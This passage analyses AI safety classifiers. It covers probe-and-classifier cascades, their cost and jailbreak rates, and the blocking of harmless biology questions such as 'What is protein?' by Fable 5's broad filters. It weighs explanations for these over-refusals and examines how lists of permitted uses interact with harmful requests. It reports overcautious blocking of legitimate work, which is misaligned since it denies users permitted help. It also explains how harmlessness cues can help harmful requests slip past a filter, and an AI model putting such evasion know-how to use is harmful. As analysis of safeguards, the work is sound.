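In the final design, a linear probe on Claude's own activations does the first screening. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores:

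z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

The table compares the four systems. The last column counts jailbreaks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Cost relative to the earlier design | Refusals on real traffic | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
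| Small model first, then a larger one | 28% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but the progress on errors is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the previous year's 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop didn't come from the new architecture. The final system also refused slightly more than the one before it, although the systems guarded different models at different times. At the rate testers found jailbreaks in the third system, they would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding one in the final system is weak evidence of an improvement.

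The probe's training shows how a loss function can set a default. The label "harmful" applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Harmful and harmless exchanges often begin with the same words. If the two are equally common, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the score for those shared words towards the optimal constant solution, 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the loss at each token *t* by

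w_t = e^(z_t/τ) ÷ Σ_s e^(z_s/τ)

Here z_t is the log-odds of harm, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and τ is 1 in the experiments. If a harmful exchange has just two scores, −4 for the opening and +4 for what follows, the opening gets a weight of 0.0003, so its low score adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange with the same two scores, the +4 gets nearly all the weight, and the loss is about 4. The probe therefore learns to score an exchange as harmless until evidence of harm appears. What counts as evidence still depends on the training examples.

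At the same overall refusal rate, the probe flagged harmless science requests more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did. Such errors are easy to miss in an average over all traffic. If one conversation in a thousand were about school biology, and a filter blocked half of those and nothing else, its overall refusal rate would be 0.05%.

### "What is protein?"

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but Fable 5 has extra filters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these filters trigger when they detect "topics related to" cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model or speed up frontier AI development. When a filter triggers in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

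Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch the day after the launch. Fable was answering it normally by the time the article came out.

A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, suggests that this was not an isolated error. Its pseudonymous author gave Fable 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 15 from each of eight subjects.

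| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Anthropic runs a narrower filter for chemical and biological weapons on all its recent frontier models, presumably including Opus 4.8, and that filter evidently allows questions about school biology and even virology. So the mistaken blocking seems to result from the new filters' broader target, not from filters of this type in general.

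The test covered one configuration at one point in time, with only 15 questions per subject. The filter blocked more high-school biology questions than virology questions, which looks absurd but could be chance. If the filter were equally likely to block questions from either subject, the four questions that got through would still all come from the same subject about one time in ten.

### The rules rewritten

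Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the company had deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic judged that Fable could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and that harmful requests can look like ordinary research. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

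Anthropic then rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the filter on new data made from it. In the company's tests, biology-related switches to the older model fell by about 85%. If the mix of requests stayed the same, at least 85% of the earlier switches involved requests that the new filter lets through. Anthropic checked that harmful and dual-use research requests would still "generally trigger" the filter, but did not report its recall. Fable still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the older model, because the company counts them as dual-use.

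Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its cybersecurity filters because the model was better at hacking, though it expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the company's filters as "intentionally broad" and lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026.

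Fable 5.2 came out in November. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development. An improved filter could miss fewer attacks or block fewer harmless questions. Anthropic can achieve either by moving a threshold or redrawing the rules, but to achieve both it needs a filter that better separates attacks from harmless questions.

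### Three explanations for the errors

The filter may have learned to recognise biology instead of harm. That could happen if most of the harmless training examples were about other subjects, because the topic alone would then separate harmful examples from harmless ones.

Alternatively, the score may have been sound and the threshold very low. Suppose a filter gives a maths question a harm probability of 0.001, "What is protein?" 0.03 and a request for help making a toxin 0.97. This ranking is sensible, but a threshold of 0.02 would block the protein question as well as the toxin request.

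The policy may instead have covered the whole topic. The training examples would then have labelled harmless biology as content to block, and the filter would have learned what its developers intended.

The explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Scores for harmless biology | Matched harmful and harmless biology requests | Written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the topic | High | Similar scores | Permits the harmless one |
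| Very low threshold | Low, but above the threshold | Harmful one scores much higher | Permits the harmless one |
| Broad policy | High | Similar scores | Restricts both |

Scores and matched pairs can therefore identify a low threshold, but they can't show whether a filter learned the topic by accident or by instruction. Determining that requires the written policy, and preferably the training labels too.

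The public has only one of these kinds of evidence, an outline of the policy. Users can't plot the scores because they see only whether Fable switched models and, if they use Anthropic's API, a category for the refusal. They could send matched pairs and count the blocks, but at launch they would have learned little from this because the filter blocked nearly everything in biology.

The overall pattern of blocking suggests a broad policy. Anthropic says that it blocked the topic intentionally. In the system card, written before the complaints, it had already described filters for "topics" and admitted to putting coverage ahead of precision. The outside test is also consistent with a broad policy, since the filters blocked every high-school biology question and none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

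A low threshold alone explains less. A sound harm score should rate virology above high-school biology, so the filter should have blocked virology at least as often. It blocked virology slightly less often, though that could be chance. If a low threshold had been the whole problem, Anthropic could also have raised it without rewriting the rules and retraining. Anthropic's picture of the update arranges requests along a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful and moves the filter's boundary towards the harmful end. This change is consistent with either a higher threshold or a better-trained filter.

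Fable's quick change of behaviour on "What is protein?" is also weak evidence about whether its filters learned harm as a concept or as a residual default. Anthropic could have moved a threshold, added an exception or swapped in a retrained filter. The question may not even have triggered the block, since Anthropic warns that its filters also read a user's files, search results and saved memory, and that any of these can cause one.

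The broad policy does not settle why the filter blocked the giraffe question. The biology filter's stated purpose was to restrict frontier research capabilities, which the question does not involve, and Anthropic calls such blocks false positives. Perhaps the training data labelled school biology as content to block, because a broad filter was quicker to build. Or perhaps the rules hardly mentioned school biology, and the filter grouped it with the nearest thing they did mention. In that case, a residual default would have blocked the giraffe question, even though the policy was broad on purpose. The constitution from the launch, or a sample of the filter's training examples, would show which explanation is right.

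The definition of an error also depends on the policy. Anthropic defines false positives as uses that a filter "is not intended to block". If the rules restrict all work on growing a virus, then blocking a vaccine researcher's question about it counts as correct. A company can therefore report a low false positive rate for biology while many legitimate biologists find the model useless for their work.

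### What a list of harmless uses leaves out

Sharma and colleagues consider permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal. The August update, which describes harmless uses in detail, is consistent with that view. Each described category helps the filter recognise more questions as harmless, so fewer harmless questions depend on the default.

Some harmless questions will always fall outside a filter's list of permitted uses. Suppose a filter starts from log-odds of harm of −0.5, adds 3 for signs of restricted chemistry, subtracts 3 for signs of a permitted use, adds 1 for any mention of a hazardous chemical, and blocks anything above 0. A pupil's question about acids in a chemistry lesson scores −0.5 + 1 − 3 = −2.5 and gets an answer. A beekeeper's question about treating mites with oxalic acid shows no signs of restricted chemistry or a permitted use, so it scores −0.5 + 1 = 0.5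 and is blocked. The developers can add farming to the permitted uses and retrain, but a museum curator's question about handling stuffed birds preserved with arsenic would still be blocked.

Adding a new category of examples probably helps with related categories too, as the test of the LEG guard on held-out topics suggests. Beekeeping examples might well keep the filter from blocking gardeners' questions by mistake, but how far this effect extends would have to be tested. Rewording and translating the examples makes the filter less sensitive to phrasing but adds no new subjects.

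Coverage within a category is also limited, because a language model generates the questions. If it writes about medicines like a textbook, a worried parent's misspelled message about a child who has swallowed tablets may still be unfamiliar to the filter. Cunningham and colleagues suggest adding data that better represents real traffic and generating examples aimed at the boundary they want the filter to learn.

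Permitted categories can also help harmful requests get through, because anything the filter learns to count as a sign of harmlessness lowers the score of a harmful request that contains it. In the example above, a request with signs of both restricted chemistry and a permitted use scores −0.5 + 1 + 3 − 3 = 0.5, just enough to be blocked. If the developers lowered the constant by 1 to help the beekeeper, the filter would allow this request too.

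Some requests belong to both lists however carefully anyone writes them. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. Two people could send the same request about either subject, one to make a medicine and the other to make a weapon, and a filter that checks only the text has to treat them alike. For these cases, Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers separate access.
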